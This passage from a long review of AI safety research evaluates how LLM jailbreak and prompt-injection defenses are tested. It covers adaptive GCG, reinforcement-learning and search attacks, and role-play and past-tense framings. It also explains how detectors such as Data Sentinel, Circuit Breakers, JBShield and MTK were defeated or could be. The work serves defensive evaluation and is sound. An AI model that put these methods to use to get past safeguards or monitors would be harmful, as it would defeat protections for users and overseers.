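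Others reply that universities can sometimes run only small, noisy tests, because attacks on text take so much computation per request. Small tests are also enough when the effect is large. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that used only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model could succeed very often. They also acknowledge that image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticized its standard metrics.

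These are good reasons to publish small studies, but they do not justify ranking defenses on differences that the studies can't detect. As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They acknowledge that this could fail if reviewers began to accept results from the subset alone.

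### Narrower problems

Schwinn and colleagues propose that some researchers should study simpler problems with clear answers. A benchmark could cover one kind of harm, such as a model using slurs, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. A developer could test search algorithms by training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Testers would know that a solution exists, as with the GPT-2 puzzles that Carlini and colleagues built in 2023, so they could attribute any failure to the search algorithm.

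They also suggest scoring attacks by how likely they make an affirmative answer, which would remove the need for a judge. This idea is weaker, because Beyer and colleagues showed that the usual affirmative phrases are far less natural for some models than for others. An attack can also elicit the phrase but get a refusal in the next sentence.

Rando and colleagues similarly favor formal sub-problems for papers that aim at scientific understanding. They argue that researchers who can't solve a small, well-defined problem have little hope of solving the general one. For papers about real security, they think showing that an attack works is still useful even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. They ask researchers to say which aim a paper has.

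Narrower problems are less realistic. Rando and colleagues record the objection that jailbreak research is messy because it finally deals with real attackers instead of toy problems. A defense could pass a test on slurs with little more than a list of forbidden words, which would do nothing against a request for weapons instructions. Similarly, image defenses that did well against small pixel changes could fail against simple changes in color. Schwinn and colleagues also acknowledge that people, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models. A benchmark that allowed only one narrow kind of attack would probably have missed this.

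Schwinn and colleagues present the simpler problems as a complement to realistic tests. The hidden-key model seems most useful in that role, because testers could use it to learn which search algorithms are strong enough to rely on. They would still have to attack the defense itself to learn whether it works.

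## What happens when fixed tests are replaced by adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues attacked their twelve defenses with far more effort than a fixed test involves. All their attackers repeat the same cycle: they try some inputs on the defended system, score the results, keep the best inputs and use them to produce new ones. They used four sources of new inputs:

- GCG, which needs the model's weights and which they used only on RPO
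- a language model without safety training that improved through reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each request
- a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attacks so far and another model rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries per case
- more than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes and could watch what the attacked system did.

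The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defense paper. Its scores were based partly on the probability the target model assigned to the desired output, which a chat window doesn't show. Otherwise the algorithms were nearly the same for every defense, and they adapted mainly through feedback from the defended system. They were less tailored to each defense than the hand-built attacks that broke image defenses. Nasr and colleagues seem to have run the published version of GCG against RPO, so that test was closer to a generic automated attack.

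### Results on prompt injections

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks and some of the data it reads contains an injection. They used 80 cases, and compared their search with a fixed attack template that comes with the benchmark. The attack success rates below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last two rows:

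| Defense | What the attacker saw | Fixed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's output | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Agent's output | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Agent's output | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Output and detector's score | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Output and detector's score | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Output and detector's score | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Output and detector's score | 0% | 71% |
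| MELON | Agent's output | 0% | 89% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | Agent's output | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B) | Agent's output | 5% | 96% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are injection detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and flags any tool use that occurs in both runs. The 89 percent figure for MELON probably reflects an attacker who knew this design. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeed against it only 2 percent of the time.

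The search defeated nearly every defense, but the fixed attack had already worked fairly well against some of them. Only PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor let through almost as many fixed attacks as Gemini did with no defense. Running the fixed attack on both the defended and undefended models would have been enough to show that these three defenses did little here.

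Nasr and colleagues write that the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. That figure appears to come from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model that the fixed attack beat only 5 percent of the time even without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model.

GPT-5 Mini is an extreme case of the same problem. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without an added defense, so even a defense that did nothing would get a perfect score on a fixed test. The search succeeded 75 percent of the time without an added defense, and between 47 percent (Spotlighting) and 81 percent (Protect AI) of the time with one.

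Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses don't make a model more robust, but Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit that conclusion well. The drop from 75 to 47 percent is larger than sampling error would normally produce in an 80-case test. Luck in the search may explain part of the drop, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per case and found that its results varied a lot between runs. They also expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini whichever of these defenses it used.

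### Results on jailbreaks and hidden checks

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly jailbreak defenses. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers. RPO's developers had optimized its defensive string against earlier jailbreaks and the output of other automated attacks. One prompt that got past RPO presented the request as background for a spy thriller, a very common kind of jailbreak.

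The same attacker also broke two injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested on other benchmarks. It beat StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, in every case they tried, usually by imitating messages from the system's operator. The other defense, Data Sentinel, asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead.

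The Data Sentinel paper had already tested its detector against GCG and some handmade adaptive attacks, and the detector missed almost none of them. The reinforcement-learning attacker also did badly at first. It was rewarded for inputs that let the detector repeat the key while changing the main model's task. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. In the end, the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defense. This resembles the fourth error from image research, in which a paper includes an adaptive attack that doesn't target the defense's weak point.

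Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring method. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. These attacks scored highly but showed little about the defense. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such successes.

### The human attackers

People broke every challenge they faced. For each of the 29 combinations of defense and model that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded on 69 percent of them.

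This comparison favors the people, because it counts a success by any of up to several hundred participants but only a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One skilled person and one automated search were therefore about equally effective, and much of the group's advantage came from having many people try. A popular chatbot also has many users, so the collective figure may still be more realistic for a public product.

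The contest included an undefended version of each challenge. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24 percent of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9 percent without it. With MELON, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11 percent to 0.4 percent. These rates are hard to interpret because they depend on who took part and what they chose to submit. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting variations of it. PromptGuard probably did not help the attackers, but there is no sign in these results that it hindered them. MELON may have made successful attacks on that model much rarer, though participants still found some.

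### How far the results extend

The twelve attack success rates cannot be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original setup where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. A defense with a rate of 71 percent might have done worse than one with a rate of 96 percent if both had faced the same attack on the same cases.

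Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising group of injection defenses. Systems such as CaMeL set the steps an agent will take before it reads any untrusted data, so an injection can't add new ones. The attack would certainly have failed against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, which is why they were excluded. Nasr and colleagues note that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The approach wouldn't help against jailbreaks, because there the attacker is the person giving the instructions.

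The study tests two jailbreak defenses on one benchmark and reports no results for the same models without the defenses. One of the two, Circuit Breakers, has a longer record of testing.

### Three tests of Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed changing what happens inside a model when it starts to produce harmful text. Their method trains the model on two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary. If *r*₀(*x*) is the original model's internal representation of a text *x* and *r*(*x*) is the representation in the model being trained, the training minimizes

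$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(r_0(x_s),r(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|r_0(x_r)-r(x_r)\|_2,$$

where *x*ₛ is a harmful text and *x*ᵣ an ordinary one. The first term pushes the representation of harmful text away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The second keeps the representation of ordinary text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal.

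Zou and colleagues argued that this would work against any attack, because a model has to pass through such representations to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. They tested two models with a wide range of attacks that they had not used in training. The average attack success rate fell from 77 to 10 percent on Mistral 7B and from 38 to 4 percent on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss of general ability. Some attacks did better than average, including PAIR, which rewords requests and succeeded against the defended Mistral model 23 percent of the time.

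The tests included an embedding-space attack, which Zou and colleagues considered unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler found its low success rate suspicious and changed the attack in three ways, without tuning any settings. They replaced the optimizer with one that uses only the sign of the gradient. They started the search from a sentence asking the model to comply instead of a row of x's, because the original starting point had made the models drift into writing more x's. They also generated 20 answers for each request during the search and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The success rates were as follows:

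| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no defense | 92% | 80% |
| Original attack, Circuit Breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| First two changes, Circuit Breakers | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| All three changes, Circuit Breakers | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes improved the attack without requiring more resources. The third also gave the attack more chances per request, and the judge model more chances to err. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. The judge also missed 3 harmful answers among 20 that it had called safe. The 100 percent figure is therefore probably close to correct.

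This result showed that the defended models could still produce harmful text, contrary to the idea that Circuit Breakers removes the ability. It was weaker evidence about what chatbot users could do, because they can't enter embeddings. The 2025 test by Nasr and colleagues provided stronger evidence on that point, because their attacker found ordinary text prompts that worked on every request. The attacker had advantages over a typical user, including 160 attempts per request and access to output probabilities.

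Neither result shows how much harder the defense made an attacker's work. The revised embedding-space attack also succeeded every time against three models without Circuit Breakers, though those were not the models Zou and colleagues had modified.

### Fixed and adaptive tests side by side

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven prompt-injection defenses: four detectors or hidden checks, two prompting defenses and MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks included a version of the search from Nasr and colleagues and five others. The paper also proposes a new defense, so its authors had an interest in showing that existing ones fail.

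For each defense, He et al. compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average across defenses, and the adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well on the fixed tests, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

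However, He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of computation. They chose those 40 because a simple fixed attack had already succeeded on them when the model had no defense. This choice tends to exaggerate the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

Suppose a fixed attack beats a defense in 42 of 420 cases, or 10 percent, and all 42 are among the 140 cases in which the undefended model is vulnerable. Running the same attack on only those 140 cases would give a success rate of 30 percent. The rate would rise by 20 points, as much as it did on Qwen3-4B, without any adaptation.

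Taking the highest rate adds another distortion. With 40 cases, a measured rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so the highest of six such rates is probably partly due to luck. Luck affects rates from 420 cases much less.

The results for the undefended model help to separate the effect of adaptation from the choice of cases. These are the average success rates on Qwen3-4B across all the attacks of each kind:

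| Defense | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% |
| Spotlighting | 29% | 28% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17% | 16% |
| Data Sentinel | 23% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 10% | 28% |
| MELON | 4% | 21% |
| PIGuard | 3% | 34% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4% | 13% |

The choice of cases is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it should have raised the rate for the undefended model too, and that rate stayed about the same. The rate also stayed about the same for the two prompting defenses. It rose most for PIGuard, which learned to recognize injections from examples, and PIGuard gave no protection on the 40 vulnerable cases. This pattern is good evidence that adaptation mattered, and better than the headline gap.

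The flat rate for the undefended model also shows that the adaptive attacks in this study were fairly weak. A simple fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model on each of the 40 cases, so a good search should have beaten it on nearly all of them. The genetic search, which He and colleagues modeled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, succeeded on only 57.5 percent. The model's limited ability can't explain this, because it had already carried out the injected tasks under the fixed attacks. The defenses may therefore be weaker than the table suggests.

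### Public jailbreaks against input-side defenses

A defense can also fail against attacks that were not adapted to it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and ran them against defenses that inspect or alter the input. Nobody had tuned the prompts against these defenses; they were written in ordinary prose and used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios.

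Pratap and colleagues predicted that the defenses would fail because each assumes something about attacks that isn't true of these prompts. Erase-and-check looks for a harmful request with an attack string attached, but a role-play scenario has no separate string to erase. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt with random character changes and follows the majority of the answers, which works if the attack depends on exact characters. Semantic smoothing paraphrases the prompt several times, and self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words and has the model fill them in. Both tend to preserve the jailbreak because they tend to preserve the prompt's meaning.

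They tested six open models. Four of them refused all 100 prompts with no defense in place, so a defense had nothing to improve there. Most of the information comes from the other two:

| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16% |
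| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 12% |

None of the defenses helped much on average. Attacks succeeded equally often whether erase-and-check erased 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts at any of five thresholds, which fits earlier evidence that such filters detect little besides gibberish. The clearest improvement was on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate.

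Pratap and colleagues also claim that defenses can make models less safe. They cite eleven combinations of model and defense with a higher rate than the undefended model, including SmoothLLM on Phi-4, where the rate rose by 14 points. Five of the eleven involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter. Both defenses only block prompts, so they can't make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet the measured rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 percent with erase-and-check. Such increases probably come from random variation or differences in setup between runs.

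If the test can produce a false increase of 11 points, an increase of 14 is weak evidence of harm. The 14-point increase had a *p*-value of about 0.03, but it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The audit also covered attacks that spread a request over four conversational turns. Although a monitor checked the whole conversation after each turn, 42 percent of these attacks succeeded. Success rates ranged from 5 to 76 percent even on the four models that had refused every single-prompt attack. Pratap and colleagues list the 42 percent as 28.8 points above the undefended rate, but that rate is for single prompts. They report no results for multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so the comparison shows that multi-turn attacks are effective but doesn't measure how much the monitor helped.

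The monitor flagged 12 percent of the successful jailbreaks and 15 percent of the other conversations, so in this test it was no better than chance. Its developers had reported a 93 percent success rate on a different benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of the decision rule that was missing from the original paper, and their version may be worse than the original.

Results on a fixed attack set like this one are much better evidence when a defense fails than when it passes. If prompts that anyone can copy from the internet get past a defense, a determined attacker will too.

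### Comparing with the undefended system

Moving from a fixed test to an adaptive one usually changes two things at once. The attacker tries harder in general, and the attack takes account of the defense. A large rise in the success rate shows that the fixed test gave a poor picture of the risk, but not how much protection the defense gives. For that, a tester needs to run the same attack on the same system without the defense. If the attack succeeds at a rate *u* without the defense and *d* with it, the defense stops a share

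$$1-\frac{d}{u}$$

of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. All seven defenses that He and colleagues tested also appear in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The results for PIGuard and MetaSecAlign show how much the two kinds of test can differ:

| Defense | Study | Fixed attacks stopped | Adaptive attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 29% |
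| PIGuard | He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 90% | None |
| MetaSecAlign | Nasr and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 4% |
| MetaSecAlign | He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 89% | 61% |

Each study compared a defended system with an undefended one under the same attacks, and both defenses stopped most fixed attacks but far fewer adaptive ones. The two studies report very different results for MetaSecAlign under adaptive attack. Their base models differ, but the strength of the attacks probably matters more. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat the undefended Llama model every time, while the attacks by He and colleagues often failed even without a defense. MetaSecAlign seems to stop moderately strong attacks but fail against stronger ones.

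When an attack almost always succeeds with or without a defense, the number of attempts it needs is more informative than its success rate. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 14 attempts to break the undefended Llama model and 37 to break MetaSecAlign. On Gemini, it needed 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate PIGuard's effect. Even so, an automated attacker can make 46 attempts very quickly. PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

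The most useful missing comparison for Circuit Breakers is how often Schwinn and Geisler's intermediate attack, which has only the first two changes, succeeds on the original Mistral and Llama 3 models. It beat the defended models a little over half the time, so it was strong enough to find weaknesses but not so strong that every model would fail. If it succeeds almost every time on the original models, Circuit Breakers still stopped nearly half the attempts by a fairly strong attack. If it succeeds only about half the time on those models too, the protection in the first test came entirely from a badly chosen optimizer and starting point.

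## Adaptive tests run by the defense's own authors

Some papers on jailbreak defenses now include an adaptive test that the authors ran themselves. Critics have asked for such tests, but a weak one is little evidence that a defense works, as image-classifier research and the first test of Circuit Breakers showed.

### An adaptive attack that did worse

Jain and colleagues (2023) tested several defenses, including retokenization, which splits some of a prompt's tokens into smaller pieces, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but the split can disrupt a GCG attack string, which often depends on its exact tokens. On Vicuna, retokenization reduced GCG's success rate from 79 to 52 percent.

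Jain and colleagues then adapted GCG by restricting it to single characters separated by spaces, which retokenization can't split. This attack succeeded only 11 percent of the time with the defense on, probably because the restriction left GCG few strings to search.

An attacker who knows about the defense can still use ordinary GCG, so the best estimate of the risk from these two tests is 52 percent. Jain and colleagues published both figures, but if they had reported only the adaptive attack's 11 percent, the defense would have looked much stronger than it is. An adaptive attack's success rate is not a useful upper bound on what an attacker can achieve when an unadapted attack does better.

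### JBShield

JBShield, a defense presented at USENIX Security 2025, computes two scores from a model's internal state as the model processes a prompt. The toxic score is based on how the internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests, and the jailbreak score is based on how it differs between known jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

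According to *Revisiting JBShield*, JBShield's developers adaptively tested the defense by changing GCG's objective to weaken the toxic score and strengthen the jailbreak score. They reported an attack success rate of zero on Llama 3 8B. They did not describe the loss function in detail, and no code for the test was public when *Revisiting JBShield* came out.

The re-examination used the same model and gave the attacker full access to it and to JBShield, including the thresholds. It allowed up to 600 GCG steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests and tried several objectives:

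| What the search tried to reduce | Successes out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 6 |
| The jailbreak score | 0 |
| Both scores, with equal weight | 14 |
| The toxic score | 47 |
| The toxic score and the tendency to refuse | 47 |

These counts come from the paper's percentages, which exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate string, so the paper's headline success rate is 53.4 percent (47 of 88) instead of 47 percent (47 of 100). The last attack in the table, which the paper presents as clearly the best, succeeded on no more requests than the attack on the toxic score alone.

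An attacker has to push only one of JBShield's scores below its threshold. JBShield's developers had considered this weakness, since their own attack also tried to lower the toxic score. Their result of zero probably came from a poor loss function or a poor search. This can easily happen, since giving the jailbreak score equal weight reduced the number of successes in the table from 47 to 14.

The count of 47 successes may be an underestimate. The search stopped once a prompt got past the detector and the model didn't refuse, which took about 40 steps on average. A judge model then found that 41 of the 88 resulting answers were not harmful, and a longer search might have turned some of them into successes. When the researchers recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and attacked each version anew, the attack succeeded on 38 to 59 requests. A second component of JBShield,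 which alters the model's internal state to restore refusals, reduced the number of successes from 47 to 27.

### The replacement for JBShield

*Revisiting JBShield* also proposes a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls whether it refuses. RTV measures how closely the state lines up with this direction at three layers and at each of the prompt's last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual they are:

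$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the list of 15 numbers for prompt *x*, *μ* is the average list for a reference group, and *Σ* describes how the numbers vary together within that group. RTV computes this distance for a group of harmless prompts and a group of plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusals.

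RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts. The researchers then adapted GCG to attack RTV, with full knowledge of the detector and up to 600 steps per request. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield. Most of the extra steps came from failed searches that ran close to the limit, since successful ones averaged 181 steps. This suggests that running the same search longer would not have helped much.

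The attack itself may be faulty, however. The simpler of the two adaptive attacks on RTV minimizes

$$L=-\cos(r_{18},h_{18})+\frac{\lambda}{d_+^2+\epsilon},$$

where *r*₁₈ is the refusal direction at layer 18, *h*₁₈ is the model's internal state there, *d*₊ is the distance from the harmless group, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper describes the fraction as pushing prompts toward the harmless group. But the fraction gets smaller as *d*₊ grows, so minimizing it pushes prompts away from that group and makes them easier to detect. The stronger attack includes the same fraction.

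This may be a misprint, but if the code matches the formula, the attack was working against its own goal. That would fit the pilot test, in which the smallest of the five values of *λ* worked best, and the paper's explanation that the attack is difficult because the two parts of its loss conflict. The pilot is weak evidence either way, because it used only 20 requests, and at success rates this low each value would have produced about one success.

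RTV's results on stored prompts raise the same concern as the retokenization test. RTV caught only 29 of 50 prompts from PAIR, the attack that rewords requests, although nobody had adapted them to RTV. JBShield caught 77 percent of PAIR prompts. The RTV paper doesn't report how many of the 21 undetected prompts produced harmful answers, so the 42 percent that got past RTV is not directly comparable with the 7 percent success rate of the attack designed to beat it. But if even a fifth of those 21 prompts produced harmful answers, PAIR did better than that attack.

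The 7 percent figure comes from a self-test, and an outside team should repeat it before anyone relies on the result. The first attack on JBShield succeeded on only 6 requests. If the researchers had stopped there, JBShield would have looked about as strong as RTV does now.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, propose MTK, a detector that follows a prompt through every layer of the model. The defender stores the model's internal states for 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. Harmless prompts should have harmless neighbors at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to look harmful in some layers and harmless in later ones. MTK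 flags prompts whose sequence of ranks is unusual.

In their adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and ran GCG for 1,000 steps with a two-part loss like the one Jain and colleagues used against the perplexity filter. Here the second part rewards evading MTK. They tried three versions of this part with nine different weights on Llama 2 7B, and one combination of version and weight on Vicuna 7B. They report that at most 19 percent of attacks both jailbroke the model and evaded MTK. Similarly tailored attacks against four other detectors had average success rates of 60 percent on Llama 2 and 88 percent on Vicuna.

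This self-test is more thorough than many, but the comparison may favor MTK. The attack could use gradients to reduce the other detectors' scores directly. Ranks have no useful gradient, so the attack on MTK had to use distance-based substitutes. Image defenses with the same obstacle failed once attackers worked around it.

GCG already runs the model on every shortlisted candidate, so an attacker with full access could include MTK's actual score when choosing among them. None of the three reported attacks did this.

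Zhang and colleagues consider the third substitute the strongest because it imitates MTK's use of neighbors. At each layer, it takes the prompt's average squared distance from the harmless reference prompts and subtracts its average squared distance from the harmful ones. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{2}{D}\,h\cdot(\bar m-\bar b)+\text{constant},$$

where *h* is the prompt's internal state, *D* is its number of dimensions, and *b̄* and *m̄* are the average states of the harmless and harmful reference prompts. The attack therefore only pushes the prompt in the direction that leads from the harmful average to the harmless one. That may often improve the ranks, but the loss contains no information about which reference prompts are nearby, which is what MTK measures.

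A lower *λ* might also have produced a stronger attack. The highest reported rate, 19 percent, came from the second substitute at *λ* = 0.1, the lowest value tested. The rate was 3 percent at 0.2, and at 0.3 the attack no longer jailbroke the model. A tester should extend the range when the best result lies at its edge. Zhang and colleagues did use 0.05 against one of the other detectors.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the 19 percent by multiplying the share of attacks that jailbroke the model by the share that MTK missed. The product equals the share that both jailbroke the model and evaded MTK only if the two outcomes are independent, or if the second share covers successful jailbreaks alone. The second share seems to cover all attacks, because Zhang and colleagues report a detection rate of 100 percent even for settings where no jailbreak succeeded. In one setting, 38 percent of attacks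 jailbroke the model and MTK missed 48 percent. The product is 18 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 38 percent.

SAA, which combines a prewritten template with random search, may be a better starting point for an adaptive test than GCG. In the unadapted tests with Vicuna as the target, MTK did worst on SAA. It would rate a randomly chosen SAA prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.7 percent for GCG. Random search also needs no gradient, so a tester could easily adapt it to use MTK's score.

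Both models in the adaptive test date from 2023, and Vicuna is a modified Llama 2, so the results may not carry over to newer models. The paper reports success rates only after all 1,000 steps, so readers can't tell whether the rates were still rising. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat MTK.

### DoubtProbe

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that needs no access to a model's internal state. One language model turns a prompt into a structured description, another tries to rebuild the prompt from that description alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If important content is missing, an attacker may have hidden it in an unusual form, such as code. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either the comparison or this check finds a problem.

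On stored prompts, DoubtProbe reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, from 23.7 to 3.3 percent. It also refused about 2 percent of harmless requests. Yin and colleagues recognized that stored prompts can't respond to a defense, so they ran three published attacks live against the defended model, with 100 harmful requests:

| Live attack | Model that wrote or revised the prompts | Attack success rate |
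|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | GPT-4o | 4% |
| PAIR | Vicuna 13B | 10% |
| AutoDAN-GA | GPT-4o | 22% |

Yin and colleagues call these attacks adaptive because the attackers revise their prompts in response to the defended system. The attackers saw only the system's final answers and learned about DoubtProbe only from those. DoubtProbe's version of PAIR used a small model from 2023, so a newer model might well have done better.

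Live PAIR succeeded about twice as often as stored PAIR prompts, which succeeded 4.9 percent of the time. The difference is not statistically significant at these sample sizes, and the live test may have used a different standard of success. The AutoDAN-GA result is a clearer reason to doubt the 3.3 percent average. The paper's main results give one final rate for each live attack, so they don't show whether more attempts would have raised the rate.

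The best live attack succeeded 22 percent of the time, no better than some of the stored prompts. DAN prompts, a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, succeeded 24.9 percent of the time with DoubtProbe and 42.8 percent without it. The DAN prompts and the live attacks used different harmful requests, so the small gap between their success rates means little. Still, an attacker who can copy prompts that work a quarter of the time has little reason to start with a search that does no better.

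Yin and colleagues explain that DAN prompts get through because a coherent story stays intact when DoubtProbe breaks it down and rebuilds it, so the comparison reveals little wrong with it. An attack adapted to DoubtProbe would start from such stories and refine the ones that pass. It might also try to mislead the language models inside the defense, since they process text the attacker wrote.

### Questions for judging a self-run test

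These cases suggest several questions to ask about an adaptive test:

- **Did the adaptive attack beat every unadapted one?** In the retokenization test it did much worse. The live attacks on DoubtProbe failed to beat stored DAN prompts.
- **Did the attack target what the defense measures?** The attacks on MTK used averages and distances in place of its ranks. The printed formula for the attack on RTV rewards prompts that are easier to detect.
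- **Did the testers tune the attack?** Changing the weights in the loss raised the number of successes against JBShield from 14 to 47. The best value of *λ* for MTK lay at the edge of the range.
- **Had success stopped rising?** The step counts for RTV offer some evidence that it had. The final rates for MTK do not.
- **Did the testers count successes directly, over all requests?** MTK's 19 percent is a product of two rates. The 53.4 percent against JBShield leaves out 12 failed searches.
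- **How capable were the models on each side?** MTK's adaptive test used small target models from 2023, and DoubtProbe's PAIR test used one as the attacker.
- **Can someone else repeat the attack?** The first adaptive test of JBShield came with neither a detailed loss function nor public code, so outsiders could not find out why it failed.

A test can do well on all of these questions and still miss a stronger attack, so they are more useful for spotting weak tests than for confirming that a test is strong.

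### Insiders and outsiders

People who propose a defense benefit if it survives testing, because a paper about a working defense is easier to publish. This can affect even an honest test. When an attack fails, the developers have the result they hoped for and may stop, while someone trying to break the defense has a reason to change the attack and try again. *Revisiting JBShield* tried objectives of three kinds against another team's detector, with many combinations of weights and layers, but only two against its own.

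Outsiders who propose a replacement defense also have an interest in the result, because they benefit if the older one fails. This applies to RTV's developers when they tested JBShield and to Zhang and colleagues when they attacked four rival detectors. But a successful attack is easier to verify than a failed one. Anyone with the system can run the prompts that worked and read the answers, whereas an attack may fail only because the attacker made a mistake.

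The best argument for self-testing is that developers know their defense best. They have the code and know which assumptions the design depends on. All three 2026 papers name a plausible weakness: fluent prompts and embedding-space attacks for RTV, prompts that stay close to harmless ones at every layer for MTK, and coherent role-play for DoubtProbe. Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit the weakness they named, but only through substitutes for MTK's score. The adaptive tests of RTV and DoubtProbe mostly did not target the weaknesses named in their papers.

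Developers could therefore help outsiders by describing the attack they consider most dangerous and releasing the code for the defense and their own attacks. Zhang and colleagues have made their code public, so another team could test MTK with an attack that uses its actual score. RTV's developers promise to release their code after peer review, and its release would also settle whether the formula in their paper is a misprint.

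## How much the tester should know and how many tries to allow

Publishing a defense's code helps outside testers, but it also helps attackers, so a company may prefer to keep its safeguards secret. It may also limit how many times anyone can try to get past them. Researchers disagree about whether a test should give a defense credit for secrecy or for limits on attempts.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

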